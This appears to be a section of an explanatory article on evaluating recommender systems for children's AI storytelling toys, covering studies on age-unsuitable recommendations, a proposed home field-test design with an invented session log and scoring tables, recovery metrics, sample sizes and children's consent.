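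Training on children alone didn't help, possibly because it left so little data, from 218 children for films and 266 for books. Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera's *The Impact of Mainstream-Driven Algorithms on Recommendations for Children* (2025), which this study repeats, had found that child-only training improved the genre match for one method, but that result did not hold up on the new data. A company therefore can't assume that a recommender that works for children's songs will work for their stories, or that a children-only version will be better.

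### Accurate and still unsuitable

A recommender can also predict a child's choices well and still offer things that are wrong for a child. In *When Preference Is Not Enough*, Ungruh, Bellogín and colleagues (2026) ran eight recommenders on film ratings from 6,034 people, 222 of them under 18, and on a year of anime viewing by 39,377 people, about one in six aged 13 to 17. By the usual accuracy score, the recommenders were only slightly less accurate for children than for other users.

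The researchers then looked up the age ratings of each child's top 25 recommendations. Depending on the recommender, 42% to 45% of the films and 32% to 48% of the anime were rated R or higher, which they considered unsuitable for anyone under 17. For a 16-year-old anime viewer, about 11 of the 25 were too mature.

Children's own viewing explains some of this, since even the 13-year-olds had watched a good deal of R-rated anime. But 174 of the young anime viewers had never watched any, and one typical recommender still gave each of them at least one R-rated title. On average, such titles made up 26% of their lists. An accuracy score doesn't measure this, so a toy's maker needs a separate check that the toy's stories are suitable, whatever the child has asked for before.

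All three studies are about children much older than the ones who use AI toys. The youngest reported age is 12, and the film data have a single group for everyone under 18. Applying the results to younger children is risky because tastes can differ widely even between children a few years apart. In the book data, 16-year-olds' tastes were closer to adults' than to 12-year-olds'. The studies are good evidence that the usual tests can mislead, but they don't show how well any system serves a four-year-old.

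### A field test at home

Testing whether the system keeps up with a child requires watching four-year-olds use it. The test below compares it with two simple alternatives. One is a menu that learns nothing and works through five topics in order, and the other is a rule that suggests whatever the child chose last time. If the system can't beat both, its profile of the child isn't worth storing. Every version opens with one suggestion, because a menu that named three topics at once would have three chances to be right.

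1. The researchers write down in advance what will count as a switch, a right suggestion and a refusal, so that nobody can pick flattering definitions later.
2. Families use the toy for four weeks, and nobody scores those sessions.
3. For the next 12 weeks, the software alternates among the versions. Each group of three sessions includes every version once, in random order, with the same voice and the same stories.
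4. For the last ten weeks, the system runs alone.
5. Before every session, a parent lays out five picture cards and the child picks one. The toy gets no information about the cards.
6. Afterwards, a researcher who hasn't seen the toy's suggestions works out from the cards when each switch happened. A change counts only if the old favourite stays away for a month, which rules out most cases of satiation.

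Alternating the versions lets researchers compare them within one child, so they don't have to compare a chatty child with a quiet one. *Randomized Single-Case Experimental Designs in Healthcare Research* points out that a completely random order may put all of one version first and all of the other last. Groups of three prevent this and keep any version from running more than twice in a row. *Lessons learned while exploring the impact of movement-tracking feedback*, a study of children doing exercises at home, set the same limit for two versions of a game over four weeks. It then gave each child the better version alone for two more weeks to check whether the versions had been affecting each other.

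With a toy, the two versions would almost certainly affect each other. The varied menu would suggest horses now and then, and the child's reaction would give the system evidence it would never have collected alone. The weeks when the system runs alone are therefore the fairest measure of how fast it recovers. One day's stories can also leave the child tired of a topic the next day. *Model Teachers or Model Students*, a reading study with autistic children, dealt with this kind of carry-over by randomising the order of conditions and leaving as much time as possible between them. A toy should likewise use only one version a day.

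Picking a card may itself change how a child reacts. A girl who has just picked a horse card, for example, may be crosser than usual when the toy suggests a train. Leaving the cards out of some sessions at random would show how much difference they make. The test also can't detect slow influence on what a child likes, because every child gets every version. Detecting that influence would require a separate group of children for each version.

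### Scoring twenty sessions

In this invented log, the system runs alone for ten weeks. The girl's card choices switch from trains to horses at session 11, with a few one-off picks.

| Sessions | Card she picked | Toy's suggestion | What she did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Trains | Trains | Listened |
| 3 | Bears | Trains | Asked for something else |
| 4–5 | Trains | Trains | Listened |
| 6 | Ships | Trains | Listened |
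| 7–8 | Trains | Trains | Listened |
| 9 | Horses | Trains | Asked for something else |
| 10 | Trains | Trains | Listened |
| 11–12 | Horses | Trains | Listened |
| 13 | Horses | Trains | Asked for something else |
| 14 | Ships | Trains | Asked for something else |
| 15–16 | Horses | Trains | Walked off |
| 17–18 | Horses | Horses | Listened |
| 19 | Bears | Horses | Asked for something else |
| 20 | Horses | Horses | Listened |

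The cards also show what each rival would have suggested. The next table assumes that her last pick before session 1 was trains, and that the menu goes through trains, horses, ships, dinosaurs and bears in that order. A version counts as recovered once it makes two right suggestions in a row, and the table gives the number of sessions before the first of those two.

| Measure | The system | Repeat the last choice | Varied menu |
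|---|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions, all 20 sessions | 50% | 45% | 15% |
| Right suggestions, sessions 1–10 | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Right suggestions, sessions 11–16 | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Sessions needed to recover | 6 | 1 | Never recovers |
| Offers of trains after the switch | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Different topics suggested | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Sessions she refused or left | 7 of 20 | Unknown | Unknown |

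The system has the highest average accuracy, but for three weeks after the switch it was wrong every time, and even the menu that doesn't learn did better. In those six sessions she refused or left four times, compared with twice in the first ten. If the company's own log counts every story she listened to as a success, it would show a higher score of 13 out of 20, or 65%. That would include sessions 11 and 12, when she sat through a train story after picking horses. Those two sessions may be part of the reason the software took so long to detect the change.

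The lag is even harder to see in the average when switches are rare. If she had switched once in 95 sessions, six bad sessions would lower a 70% average only to about 66%. A six-session lag once a year may be tolerable, but for a child who switches every 12 sessions, the same lag would make half of all sessions bad.

Repeating the last choice recovered at once, but it was wrong in six of the first ten sessions because it also followed every one-off pick. This is the trade-off between short and long windows again, and a good system should come close to the better rival method in each period.

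Some researchers already score the period around a change separately. *PaperFlow* (2026), which recommends research papers, has people rate how it handles a change of interest and keeps that rating apart from the ordinary one. *Continual Graph Memory for Adaptive Recommendation under Intent Drift* (2026) calculates how much of the lost accuracy a system regains:

recovery = (later accuracy − accuracy just after the change) / (accuracy before − accuracy just after)

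In the girl's log, accuracy was 70% before the switch, 0% in sessions 11 to 16 and 75% in the last four. Recovery is therefore 75/70, or 107%. This ratio doesn't measure how long she had to wait, so a report should also give the number of sessions before accuracy recovered, which here was six.

### What forty families can show

The four-year-olds in Alexander and colleagues' study had about four interests each over two years, or roughly one change every eight months. At that rate, 40 children would produce only about a dozen switches in the ten weeks when the system runs alone. That is enough to tell whether recovery usually takes two sessions or six, but not whether it takes five or six. Experiments on large platforms can need millions of users to detect small effects, according to *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025), so a toy company should look only for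 large ones.

For refusals, researchers can compare two versions using data from a single child. *A Randomized Case Series Approach to Testing Efficacy of Interventions* describes the randomisation test, which recalculates the difference between the versions under every schedule the random draw could have produced. Twelve weeks at two sessions a week gives 24 sessions, or eight groups of three. Swapping the system and one rival within each group gives 2⁸ = 256 possible schedules. If the schedule actually used shows a bigger difference than all the others, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 256. The result applies to that child, and researchers need to test other children to find out whether it is typical.

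Rare harms are harder to rule out. Even if none of the 40 children becomes badly upset, the true rate could be as high as about 7%, at 95% confidence.

### When a child says no

Parents consent on a young child's behalf, but the child can still refuse. A four-year-old may do this without saying "no", by turning away, going quiet, covering the speaker or putting the toy in a cupboard. Each child has her own signs, so the researchers should ask her parents about them before the test begins. The session should end when any of these signs appears, and nobody should coax her back for the sake of the data. The researchers should also tell parents in advance that missed sessions are fine, because parents may feel obliged to keep her going.

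A child's refusal is also one of the most informative things she can do, so researchers should count it as a result. If they drop the children who quit, those who remain will be the ones who liked the toy, and its scores will rise for that reason alone. A child who permanently stops using the toy should therefore stay in the analysis. Her quitting doesn't prove the toy failed her, since she may have outgrown it.

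### Novelty and time spent

Almost any toy does well in its first week because it is new. The four unscored weeks remove some of this novelty effect, though in long studies of classroom robots, children's interest sometimes kept rising and falling for months. Novelty distorts comparisons between versions of the same toy less, because all three versions are equally new. It could still favour the varied menu early on, since young children are drawn to topics they haven't heard yet.

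Time spent with a toy is a poor measure of whether it keeps up with the child, though companies often use it to measure success. When the girl asked for something else in session 13, her session would have been longer if the toy had needed five more minutes to understand that she meant horses. A toy that prompts the child to hear one more story gets longer sessions too. Frequent use isn't reliable evidence of liking either. *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability* (2025) argues that more repeats don't necessarily mean more trustworthy feedback, because people tire of what they repeat.

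A better measure gives a lower score when the system takes more of the child's time. Kostric and Balog score a conversation by giving 1 point for each recommended film the person liked and half a point for a relevant one they had already seen, then dividing by the number of turns. Three of their systems tied for the best first guess, but by this measure one scored 0.074 and the other two 0.041. For a toy, the equivalent is the number of exchanges before the girl is listening to a story she wants. To find out whether the story did her any good, the researchers have to look beyond the toy's log, for example by asking her parents whether she still plays as much with other children.
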